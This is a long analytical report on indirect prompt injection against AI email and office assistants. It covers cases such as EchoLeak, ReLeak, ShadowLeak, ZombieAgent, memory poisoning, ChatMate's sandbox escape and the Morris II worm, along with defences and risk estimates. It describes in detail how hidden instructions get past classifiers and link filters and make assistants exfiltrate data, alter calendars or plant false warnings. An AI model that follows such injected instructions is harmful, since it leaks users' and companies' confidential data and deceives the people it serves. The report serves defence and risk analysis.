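A stranger who emails the manager doesn't know what will be in Copilot's context when it reads his message, so the EchoLeak email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in its context. Ravia considers this the clearest warning sign in the attack, because a message from outside was referring to information beyond its own contents. He calls this behaviour an LLM scope violation.

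The attack could therefore take only what was in the context at the time. If the manager asked about leave of absence, Copilot would probably fetch personnel policies, and the stranger might learn nothing about prices. But the context also included her earlier messages in the same conversation and details that Copilot had loaded in advance, such as her name and her organisation's. Ravia says the attack worked on a single question and in a longer conversation. A longer conversation would usually give the model more data to choose from.

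The route also limited how much data could leave in one request, because servers commonly reject web addresses longer than several thousand characters. That is enough room for a price or a password, but not for a long contract.

Ravia describes the result as a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity". The term is misleading because the email made Copilot reveal data, which is a breach of confidentiality, and nothing in the account shows that any data was altered.

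### SearchLeak, an attack that needs one click

A year later, in June 2026, the data security software vendor Varonis published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), an attack on the search feature of Copilot's enterprise version. The attacker's instructions arrive in a link that the victim opens, so Copilot doesn't have to retrieve an email from the attacker.

Phonandroid's *Une faille de sécurité critique dans Microsoft Copilot* explains the steps. Copilot's search page could take a question from its web address, as search engines commonly do so that people can share a search. Copilot ran this text as a prompt when the page opened, so an attacker could put his own prompt in a link. In Varonis's example, the prompt was to search the user's email, take a title from it and put the title in the address of an image.

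Here too, Microsoft had a defence against images in Copilot's answers. It wrapped each answer in a tag that makes the browser show code as plain text instead of acting on it. But Copilot displays an answer while still writing it, and Microsoft's software added the tag only at the end. By then the browser had already requested the image in the unfinished answer. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

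The browser still enforced the content security policy, so the attack had to relay the request through a server the policy allowed, and Varonis used Bing. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the relay was Bing's search-by-image feature, which fetched the picture from the attacker's address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request for them. The Teams service in EchoLeak had the same weakness.

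Phonandroid notes that none of the three flaws is especially dangerous by itself. An engineer who found only the late tag, for example, might reasonably have given it a low priority, because the content security policy should have blocked images from unknown servers.

SearchLeak's link puts the stranger's words where the manager's own question would normally be, so he doesn't have to guess what she will ask, as he would with an email. A filter that examines retrieved emails would miss his instructions. Training the model to give the user's instructions more weight than those in documents wouldn't help either, because his text arrives as the user's. He can also choose what Copilot searches for. Taler, who wrote Varonis's report, lists login codes, email messages and meeting details among the data at risk.

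However, he has to get the manager to click a link. Companies often teach staff to check where a link leads before opening it, but this one led to a genuine Microsoft domain. According to The Next Web, link-filtering tools were unlikely to flag it for the same reason.

After the disclosure, Thailand's national computer emergency team (ThaiCERT) published *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. It advises administrators to look for Copilot search links with unusual text, to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service, and to review what each employee can open. The first two measures help against SearchLeak and close copies of it, while narrower permissions would also reduce what a future attack could steal.

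### ReLeak and its three exits

Copilot could do more when Cato's team returned to it in 2026 than it could at the time of EchoLeak. Faisal (2026) points out in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that each added ability, such as writing files or running code, had become another way for data to leave.

The attacks still began with an email that got past Microsoft's defences against injected instructions. According to TechRadar, Cato found that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a business requirement. Copilot was evidently weak against wording common in ordinary office mail. Nasr and colleagues had found the same weakness in other defences.

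Reports differ on what the victim has to ask Copilot. In Faisal's account, any ordinary work question can bring the email into Copilot's context, whereas TechRadar describes a request to manage the inbox, which would be much more likely to bring in a stranger's new message.

**Images fetched through Bing.** The first exit (CVE-2026-124115) closely resembles EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential data into the address of a Markdown image, and the browser loaded the image automatically. As Infosecurity Magazine reports from Cato's findings, Bing then fetched the address and so passed the data to the attacker's server. (TechRadar names Teams as the relay, which was the service used in EchoLeak.)

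Bing was already on the list of permitted image servers that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis showed in June 2026 that Bing could relay stolen data, and later that summer Cato told Microsoft about a way to send data out through Bing. The published accounts don't establish whether both attacks used the same Bing feature. Either Microsoft had fixed a different part of SearchLeak and left that feature able to relay data, or Bing had at least two features that would contact an outsider's server. In both cases, Microsoft had not made every service on its list safe.

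In the second way of taking data out (CVE-2026-124132), the email made Copilot create a file containing a link with the confidential data in its address. Copilot saved the file to the user's OneDrive or SharePoint storage, where a Microsoft background process opened it and visited the link. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

The data could leave even after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak: furto di dati tramite Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a less dependable source, says that the requests reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the conversation, without the user opening the file.

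Public accounts don't identify the background process. Cloud services routinely process new files to index them, make previews or check them for malware, and any of these jobs might follow a link. A content security policy can't prevent this, because only browsers enforce such policies and no browser is involved. Removing links from Copilot's answers wouldn't help either, because the link is in the file.

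**Code that reaches the internet.** The third exit (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs short Python programs for tasks such as adding up figures in a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, and Microsoft's documentation said this sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The researchers got around the restriction, and the code sent confidential data directly to an outside server.

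This route didn't need an image, a link or a relay, so the checks on those didn't apply. A program can also send far more data than a web address can hold, though the published accounts don't include how much Cato's team transferred. Only the sandbox's network restrictions protected the data, and an administrator reading Microsoft's documentation would have had no reason to doubt them.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker could also combine the three exits, but that the team did not show them all running together.

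### What the demonstrations prove

The attacks showed that one email could take data out of a product that companies were using. Before EchoLeak, Greshake and colleagues had tested email attacks only on mock assistants, without the commercial product's filters. Ravia's team got past those filters. Reddy and Gujral describe the same sequence, from the classifier to the Teams relay, but their paper is a case study of the published attack and doesn't test it independently.

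Microsoft provides better confirmation because it patched the flaws and had no reason to exaggerate them. Outsiders can check less about ReLeak because, when Infosecurity Magazine reported on it, the public catalogue had a full record only for the code interpreter flaw.

The attacks' success rate is much less certain. Ravia reports none for EchoLeak, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Faisal gives one for ReLeak, whose prompts came from AI agents that generated and tested many versions. A published attack is the version that worked, and in a demonstration, an attack that works once in fifty attempts can look as convincing as one that works every time.

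The exit step is more predictable than some of the others. If the model writes the address correctly, a route through the link filter, such as the Teams relay, works every time until Microsoft closes it. In the earlier formula for the stranger's chance of success, this step had an invented probability of 0.5. Raising it to 1 doubles the chance of success in that example from 0.009 to 0.018, or from 9 thefts to 18 for every thousand recipients. Once Microsoft closes the route, the chance falls to zero unless the stranger has another.

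This also explains why several layers of defence gave less protection than their number suggests. An attacker with his own Copilot subscription can work on one layer at a time, as Ravia's team did. Once he finds a form of link that the filter misses, he no longer needs luck at that step, though he still needs it for Copilot to retrieve his email and for the model to follow the instructions in it.

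Criminals are not known to have used any of these attacks. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato was not aware of any ReLeak victims, but this is weaker evidence because a research firm can't see what happened in every customer's mailbox. ThaiCERT found no reports of criminals using SearchLeak.

The discoverers also have something to sell. Ravia's report offers Aim's own product as the way for readers to protect themselves, and Cato and Varonis both gain customers when companies worry about Copilot. This is a reason to be cautious about claims of being first and about Ravia's statement that existing public safeguards don't deal with scope violations. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft fixed them.

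After ReLeak, Cato said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. The classifier failed a second time and the image route returned, which gives the claim some support. But we can't fully compare the two attacks without knowing how many attempts each took. If Cato's agents needed thousands of attempts to find wording that worked, and the EchoLeak team had needed a handful, Microsoft would have made Copilot considerably harder to attack.

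### The barriers and their assumptions

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and ReLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Public accounts contain little detail about which part of each attack chain Microsoft changed.

| Barrier | Assumption behind it | Why it failed | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPIA classifier | Injected instructions look different from ordinary office requests | EchoLeak's email addressed the employee, and ReLeak's used a business requirement | No specific change reported, and ReLeak got past it again |
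| Removal of outside links | The filter recognises every form of link and image | It missed reference-style Markdown | Patched the EchoLeak chain |
| Search page's prompt | The user wrote the text in it | The attacker's link supplied the text | Fixed SearchLeak on its servers |
| Tag that turns code into plain text | The browser won't act on an answer before the tag is there | The browser loaded an image while Copilot was still writing | Fixed SearchLeak on its servers |
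| Content security policy | Permitted servers won't pass data to outsiders | Teams relayed it in EchoLeak, and Bing in SearchLeak and ReLeak | Patched each chain separately |
| Background processing of files | Links in a user's own files are safe to visit | Copilot had written the link on an outsider's instructions | Patched the file route |
| Code sandbox | Programs inside it can't reach the internet | The researchers got around the network restrictions | Patched the sandbox route |

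## What else can an email make an assistant do?

EchoLeak and ReLeak both took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers have sent similar messages to assistants from Google and OpenAI, and some of the results would help an attacker even if no data left the company. The attacker might plant a false warning in a summary, change the user's calendar, copy the user's mail, or keep some control over the assistant after the conversation ends.

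### A false warning in a summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an attack on the Gmail feature that uses Gemini to summarise an open message. A researcher had submitted the attack to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report flaws in AI products.

The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds an instruction in zero-size or white-on-white text. The recipient sees blank space, but Gemini receives the message's underlying code, including the hidden words. When she asks for a summary, Gemini adds a warning at the end. In the demonstration, the warning claimed that her Gmail password had leaked and gave a phone number to call. Whoever answered could ask her for the password. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect.

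This attack also needs no exit channel, so there is nothing for a firewall or a list of permitted image servers to block. The assistant only has to repeat the attacker's words in its summary, as it is designed to do with an email's content, and the user then gives away the password herself.

If the stranger put the same warning in the visible part of his email, the purchasing manager would see his name and address above it. In the summary, the warning appears in Google's panel, in the same type as the accurate sentences, and it concerns a Google account. Fox News points out that people are more likely to trust a summary because it is part of Workspace. The reports don't measure how much more, but the reasoning is plausible. She probably asked for the summary to avoid reading the message, and if she did check the message, she would not see the instruction.

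Google said it had updated its models to recognise such prompts and that it blocks phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links doesn't help when the warning contains only a phone number. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reports that Google also said nobody had used the trick in a real attack.

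Figueroa recommends removing invisible text before it reaches the model. That would easily stop this version of the attack, but not an instruction in ordinary type at the bottom of a long thread, where few people would read it.

### Actions on the user's calendar, home and phone

An attacker can do more through an assistant that can take actions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attacks on Gemini's web app, its phone app and Google Assistant, most of which the researchers demonstrated on their own accounts. The attacker usually sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini read that title along with the others. In one test, Gemini deleted an event from the user's calendar.

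Google had tried to contain this kind of attack. Gemini divides its work among agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home appliances, and only a central model, the orchestrator, may start an agent. A hostile invitation therefore couldn't make the calendar agent open a window. But the calendar agent passed its results to the orchestrator, including the invitation's title, which contained instructions to wait until the user typed something like "thank you" and then start the appliance agent. The researchers used these instructions to open windows and switch on a boiler.

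On Android phones, the same delay let them open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, and start a Zoom call that streamed video of him. They also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. An email with instructions in its subject line could also start the Zoom call or leak another email's subject.

An invitation from a stranger doesn't always reach the calendar. Google lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting.

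#### How the study rated the risks

The researchers adapted a method from car security. They scored the harm to the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and used the highest of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks work at any time (3) and need only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a request that users often make (2). The average is 15/6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".

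| Result for the user | Risk | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen email, secret video, opened windows, a self-copying message | Critical | Medium |
| Stolen meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive language, boiler or lights switched on, location revealed | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted events, an unwanted download | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

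The paper reports that 73% of the threats rate high or worse, but only 10 of the 14 it lists do, which is 71%. Counting the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email, would produce 73%. More importantly, none of the six scores measures how often Gemini followed the attacker's instructions. "Very likely" means that the attack takes few resources and is easy to try.

The ratings with defences depend on a guess by Nassi and colleagues that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. This brings the average of the six scores down to 7/6 ≈ 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any score would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return stolen email to a high risk. The extra point seems easy to justify, since people working by hand beat every defence in the tests by Nasr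 and colleagues.

The study rates risks to private individuals, and some ratings would change for a company. It rates a deleted event as minor because the user can restore it. But if the manager missed a negotiation as a result, her company might lose more than $10,000, which is critical on the study's scale.

Google received the findings in February 2025. By June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and a classifier for injected instructions. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had carried them out on the working product.

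#### Private meetings in a new event

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo published another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says the attacker's instructions were in the event's description. They had no effect until the user asked about her schedule, for example whether she had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised her meetings for a particular day, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer.

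Gemini was allowed to change the user's calendar, and according to The Hacker News, many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event. The attacker therefore received the data without using a link, an image or their own server. Neither that report nor SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains which settings would let an outsider see the event. Companies more often share calendars with colleagues than with strangers, so the attack may suit an insider better than an outsider.

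Each instruction was something a user might reasonably request, so Miggo concludes that a filter looking for suspicious patterns isn't enough. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw. Android Authority reports that Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack had worked despite the changes Google made after the earlier invitation study.

### Theft through the assistant's own search

GeminiJack, a 2025 attack on Gemini Enterprise, was closer to EchoLeak. Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for large organisations, searches a company's mail, calendars and documents together. Noma Security found that hidden instructions in any of these could take effect when an employee searched for a related subject. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives the example of an employee who asks to see the company's budgets. Gemini answers her but also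 collects documents containing words such as "confidential" or "salary".

The data left the organisation in the address of an image on the attacker's server, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, which other companies use to build search tools. Google confirmed that Noma had described the problem accurately and said it had dealt with the flaw. SecurityWeek dates Noma's report to May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* dates it to June.

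### Theft that the company's network can't see

When a browser loads an image, the request starts on the user's computer, where their company has some chance of noticing it. In 2025, the security firm Radware demonstrated a theft that did not involve the user's computer.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email that looked like a note about a company restructuring. The user then asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee. The agent read a genuine message from the personnel department, then the attacker's email. It followed the attacker's instructions to put the employee's name and home address into a URL on the attacker's server and open it.

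OpenAI's computers made that request, so it never passed through the web gateway of the user's company or the monitoring software on the company's laptops. Nothing appeared on the user's screen. Radware also found no list limiting which sites the agent could visit, comparable to the restrictions on images in ChatGPT's answers.

Radware reports that the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. The team had already revised the email after several failures. At first the agent refused plain instructions to send personal data, and later it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The agent displayed part of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see why their attempts failed. The test request also suited the attack, because it covered all of that day's mail on the attacker's chosen subject. The 100% success rate therefore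 measures only how reliably the agent obeyed a refined email once it had read it.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The firm published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

#### Spelling out the data

OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them, which seemed to prevent it from adding stolen data to them.

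Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around the rule. The attacker's email supplied a separate ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. Stealing a contract price of €41.20 would take four requests, one for each digit. The attacker could then read the price from their server's log, which would list the addresses in the order ChatGPT opened them.

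A rule against changing addresses can't stop an assistant from leaking data, because its choice of which address to request can convey the data. Choosing one of *n* addresses can convey up to log₂ *n* bits. With one address for each of the 26 letters, the 10 digits and a space, the limit is about 5.2 bits per request.

This only required the user to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, the fix restricts which links from emails ChatGPT may open. Links are a better place for the control because the attacker depends on addresses that lead to his own server.

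### Instructions that stay after the chat

Each of these thefts depends on the assistant reading the hostile message. The message can work again if a later search retrieves it, but the attacker can't count on that. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) makes this point about the calendar invitations sent to Gemini. ("Promptware" means prompts that behave like malicious software.) It also notes that the invitation that started a Zoom call gave the attacker no way to send further commands. Deleting the invitation before Gemini reads it again would end the attack.

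An attacker can gain more lasting influence through an assistant's memory. ChatGPT and Gemini can both store notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. If one of those notes is an instruction from the attacker, it can reappear in a new chat even if no search retrieves the attacker's email.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this problem. ChatGPT couldn't use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, so an email it read through Gmail couldn't make it save a note there. It also wouldn't open an attacker's web addresses if they were stored in memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could read its memory first and use a connector afterwards.

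Radware's researchers used a file that the user shared with ChatGPT to plant notes in its memory. In one note, they told ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. In another, they told it to remember any sensitive information the user shared. The addresses for sending data out could stay in the email, so the rule about addresses in memory didn't prevent the theft. An attacker might be able to change the instructions by sending a new email with the same subject, though Radware doesn't report trying this.

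So the lasting version of ZombieAgent needed both an email and a file to plant the notes. An email could do both jobs only if the assistant could save a note in the same conversation in which it read the email. Nassi and colleagues include poisoned memory among their threats to Gemini, but they rely on an earlier demonstration by the researcher Johann Rehberger, which they didn't repeat. The evidence that one email can leave a permanent instruction is therefore weaker than the evidence that one can steal data.

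A false note in an assistant's memory can do harm even if no data leaves the company. Radware altered a stored medical history and got ChatGPT to give harmful advice. A false note that the manager's company prefers a certain supplier could distort her assistant's answers for months, and she would find nothing wrong with the emails she asked about.

### A live connection to Copilot

An attacker who uses a stored instruction still has to write it in advance, without knowing what the user will ask. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, published in August 2026 by Lahav of the security firm Rubrik, describes an attack without this limitation. The attacker types a prompt into the victim's Copilot session, reads the full answer and decides what to ask next. For example, he could ask which contracts the manager has, then ask for the termination clause of the most interesting one.

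ChatMate starts when a user asks Copilot about a document containing hidden instructions, which make Copilot run the attacker's program in its code sandbox. The program then escapes the sandbox and connects to the attacker. Microsoft's update guide lists the flaw as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Lahav's first article covers how the team got Copilot to run their code and gained full control inside the sandbox, but leaves the most serious flaw for a later part.

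Lahav calls ChatMate the first public case of "remote prompt execution", but he acknowledges that Reprompt, which Varonis published earlier, is similar. In Reprompt, the attacker's server sent Copilot a series of instructions, each depending on Copilot's previous answers. The attack used Copilot's ordinary internet access, and Varonis didn't publicly show a person typing whatever prompts he liked. The difference may not matter much to the victim, since in both attacks later instructions can depend on what earlier ones found.

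The document in ChatMate was one the user had chosen to ask about. The simplest way for a stranger to supply it would be as an attachment, such as a price offer that the manager then asks Copilot to summarise. For the text of an email to start the attack by itself, several more things would have to be true:

- Copilot's search would have to retrieve the part of the email that contains the instructions, without cutting it short.
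- The instructions would have to get past Microsoft's filter for injected text.
- Copilot would have to be able to run code in that conversation, and do so although the manager had asked for no calculation.
- The flaw in the sandbox would still have to be open.

Lahav doesn't describe a test of this route. ReLeak makes the first three conditions more believable because it used an email to make Copilot run code that sent data out.

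### What recurs across vendors

In all these cases, the user makes an ordinary request, and the assistant treats an outsider's text as an instruction. The harmful step then uses a feature the vendor intended, such as creating an event or opening a web page, and it varies with the product. Opening windows and starting Zoom calls depended on Gemini's links to home appliances and Android apps, while ChatMate depended on Copilot's code sandbox. Attacks that write stolen data where other people or programs will read it have worked against two vendors, through Google's calendar and, in ReLeak, through files that Copilot saved.

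New attacks have also followed the fixes at each of the three companies. Miggo's attack came after Google responded to the invitation study, ZombieAgent after ShadowLeak, and ReLeak after EchoLeak. The earlier fixes left other routes open, though they may have made those routes harder to find.

The detailed cases here involve Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. SecurityWeek reports that security companies also regularly demonstrate indirect prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude.

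Smaller vendors can add more familiar risks. The Hacker News reports four flaws in The Librarian, an independent personal assistant, through which an attacker could log in to its maker's internal systems. The report describes no attack by email. A company that gives such a product access to its mail also relies on the security of the maker's servers.

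## How far can one email reach inside an organisation?

A hostile email's reach is the data it can expose or falsify and the people whose assistants it can affect. Both depend on how the purchasing manager's company has set up its assistant, shared folders and shared accounts.

### From one mailbox to the whole company

An assistant that can read only the manager's mailbox can expose only what is in it. That is already a lot, since years of purchasing mail contain quotations, draft contracts and other people's contact details.

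If the assistant also searches the company's files and chats, an email can reach everything the recipient has permission to open, so its reach depends on who receives it. An email to the finance director can reach the payroll and the sales forecast, while the same email to a trainee may reach little worth stealing. Attacks like EchoLeak can't reach all of this material because they take only what the assistant has already fetched.

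According to People Matters, employees can open more than their employer intended because of outdated sharing settings, public links and excessive group permissions. A personnel officer might, for example, save a redundancy plan in a folder that has been open to all staff since a forgotten reorganisation. The manager doesn't know the folder exists, so the plan stays private in practice until an assistant searches for "redundancy" with her permissions.

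Here too, Copilot would access only data the user may already view, as Microsoft promises, but the user should not have had that permission. Bargury, whose firm Zenity sells security for AI agents, compares keeping sensitive data away from them to a game of Whac-a-Mole. He advises companies to assume that agents will find such data, and to concentrate on detecting exposures and reacting fast. He bases this on cases he has seen, which don't show how often a typical employee's access is too wide.

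A shared mailbox increases the number of people one message can affect. Suppose eight people use the company's invoices address, each with an assistant that searches it. The stranger's email has to get past the junk filter only once, and then any of the eight may ask a question that retrieves it. In the earlier invented example, delivery had a probability of 0.9, and the remaining three steps had a combined probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. If the eight people behave independently, the chance of at least one theft is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁸) ≈ 7%, compared with 0.9% for a single recipient. The stranger is also more likely to reach someone with wide permissions.

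A team's assistant may also read the stranger's email if a colleague pastes it into the team's channel. Zha and Wang (2026) point out in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that some agents designed for one trusted operator end up in group chats, where they may process messages from several people, including messages not addressed to them.

An email can reach furthest when the agent runs under an organisation-wide account instead of a user's. For example, a company might let one agent read every department's mail and files so that it can sort incoming requests. Delegated permissions then no longer limit the damage to what one user can access, and the email can affect anything the agent's account can open or change. According to Microsoft data reported by People Matters, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents. This figure comes from a vendor and doesn't measure how many of those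 agents have organisation-wide accounts.

Restricting the agent that reads outside mail may not be enough if it can send messages to a more powerful one. In a test by Zha and Wang, a low-privilege agent passed hostile text to an agent that could run programs. The second agent then used its own permissions to carry out the attacker's instructions. Matsuoka (2026) adds in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that if an agent's account can also alter backups, the company may be unable to restore what it has lost.

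### Writing to many people at once

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to separate recipients. With the earlier chance of 0.009 for each, the stranger's chance of at least one success among *n* independent recipients is

1 − (1 − 0.009)^*n*.

This is about 60% for 100 recipients and over 99.9% for 1,000.

But recipients in one company aren't independent, because the same junk filter checks all their mail. Suppose it either admits every copy of the message or blocks every copy, with a 0.9 chance of admitting them. The formula becomes

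0.9 × (1 − 0.99^*n*).

For 100 recipients, the chance is now about 57%, and it can never pass 90%, however many people he writes to.

The exit step is probably shared too, since a route out of the product is usually open for everyone or no one. If the stranger's route has a 0.5 chance of still being open, the formula is 0.45 × (1 − 0.98^*n*).

| Recipients | All independent | Filter decides for all | Filter and exit route shared |
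|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 60% | 57% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Just under 90% | 45% |

The average number of thefts is the same in every column, at nine per thousand recipients, but their distribution differs. In the last column, a mailing to 1,000 people produces no thefts 55% of the time and about 20 the rest of the time. A company that has had no thefts for a year may therefore have good defences, or it may not yet have received a message that gets past them.

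Matsuoka points out that the usual assumption that failures are independent does not hold when exposure is correlated. Exposure is also correlated across companies, because thousands of them use the same assistant with the same filters. A message that works against one customer may work against the others until the vendor fixes the flaw, and the fix usually protects all of them at once.

iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes an Outlook Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-55145, found by the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy. Hidden instructions in an external email could make Copilot insert internal material into replies addressed to the attacker. Microsoft's fix works only if the customer has switched on the external sender flag in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service.

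Oversharing makes these numbers worse because more recipients can open the documents the stranger wants. If only 20 people can open the redundancy plan, the second formula gives him a 16% chance of reaching it through one of them, even if every successful theft yields the plan. If all 5,000 employees can open it, his chance is almost 90%.

An attacker could also wait for the number of assistants to grow. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler imagines attackers who spend months or years collecting addresses and hold back until most people have AI reading their mail. This is a security writer's speculation, but the attack would need no new technique.

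### An email that copies itself

An untrusted sender wouldn't have to email everyone in an organisation if each mailbox passed the message on to the next. Software that spreads this way is called a worm. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes one built for email assistants and named Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The message begins with ordinary text that helps the search to retrieve it. It then tells the model to do something harmful, such as collecting contact details, and to copy the instructions into whatever it writes. In the manager's company, it would spread like this:

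1. The email arrives, and her assistant stores it with the rest of her mail.
2. She asks the assistant to draft a reply to a colleague, and the search retrieves the stranger's email as background.
3. The model writes a draft that contains details from her mail and a copy of the instructions.
4. The reply goes to her colleague, whose assistant stores it, and the process can begin again there.

This form of spread is slow because the message does nothing until somebody needs a draft for which the assistant retrieves it. In the paper's first version, Cohen and colleagues also built a faster form for assistants that automatically decide what to forward. They hid the instructions in an image attachment. As soon as the assistant processed the image, the model's output made it forward the email.

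Either form of the worm can spread only if the assistant replies automatically or users send drafts without reading them. Cohen and colleagues first considered assistants that answer mail automatically, with or without a person's approval. In their January 2025 revision, the user sends the draft, so she may notice that it contains strange instructions and a list of her contacts. An attacker could hide the instructions with invisible characters, but the researchers acknowledge that the stolen data would remain visible.

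Morris II also doesn't send the data to the attacker, because the application chooses the recipient and the model only writes the text. Cohen and colleagues say it is meant to embarrass people by exposing their information to one another. An attacker might get the data by writing to an infected user and waiting for a reply, since the Outlook flaw showed that Copilot could put internal material into a reply to an outsider.

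### How well Morris II spread

For the revised version, Cohen and colleagues built a mail assistant from standard retrieval software and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, each with 100 real emails and one copy of the worm. When the assistant read 20 emails before writing, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and data theft succeeded about 20% of the time, both when it wrote replies and when it expanded users' drafts. They conclude that the worm would spread to a new mailbox about once every five emails.

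That rate depends heavily on the mailboxes being small. The search returned twenty emails, a fifth of each mailbox, so a random email would have been among them about a fifth of the time. In another test, the search returned 70% of the mailbox. A worm that opened with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron was retrieved 77% of the time, barely better than chance, and one that opened with a friendly greeting was retrieved only 19.5% of the time. The manager's mailbox contains thousands of emails, so the stranger's message would rarely be retrieved unless he can match it to what she writes about.

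Copying was much more reliable. The researchers passed the worm through chains of 20 employees, putting it into the model's context each time so that retrieval couldn't fail. It copied itself and took some data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh employee. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model read. When the worm collected email addresses, 26% were wrong with ten emails in the context and 37% with a hundred, often because the model had made up an address from a person's name.

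These models are old, and newer ones resist injected instructions much better. However, *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the method still worked on more recent AI, and its own evaluation used Falcon3, a model from December 2024.

Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new mailboxes each infected mailbox infects on average. Suppose an infected employee sends 50 assistant-written emails to different colleagues, 20% of the emails contain a working copy of the worm, and every colleague has the same assistant. If nobody reads the drafts, each mailbox infects ten more. If people catch 95% of the copies before sending them, each mailbox infects an average of 0.5 more, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 mailboxes, including the first.

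*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at a security conference, gives a much more alarming figure. It reports that each client infected by the worm, now called RAGworm, compromises 20 new clients within one to three days. Applying this figure to a real company requires knowing how large its mailboxes are and how carefully people read their drafts.

An infection can also sustain itself across two kinds of system when it would die out in either one alone. Matsuoka calculates an example with two classes of agent, in which an infected agent infects fewer than one other in its own class on average. But the classes also infect each other, which raises the combined rate to 1.092, just above the 1 needed for early spread to continue. In the same example, isolating the agents from outside systems and controlling what they store reduces the rate to 0.381.

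### A detector for copied text

Cohen and colleagues also propose a detector called the Virtual Donkey. A worm has to repeat its own instructions, so the detector checks how much of the assistant's output matches each email it has just read, using three standard measures of text overlap. A small classifier uses these measures to decide whether the overlap is suspicious, and if it is, the user gets a warning before sending. The detector doesn't need to run another language model, so it is fast and takes little compute.

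In the main test, the detector caught every infected draft and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean ones. At that rate, an employee who sent 30 assistant-written emails a day would see a false warning about every other day.

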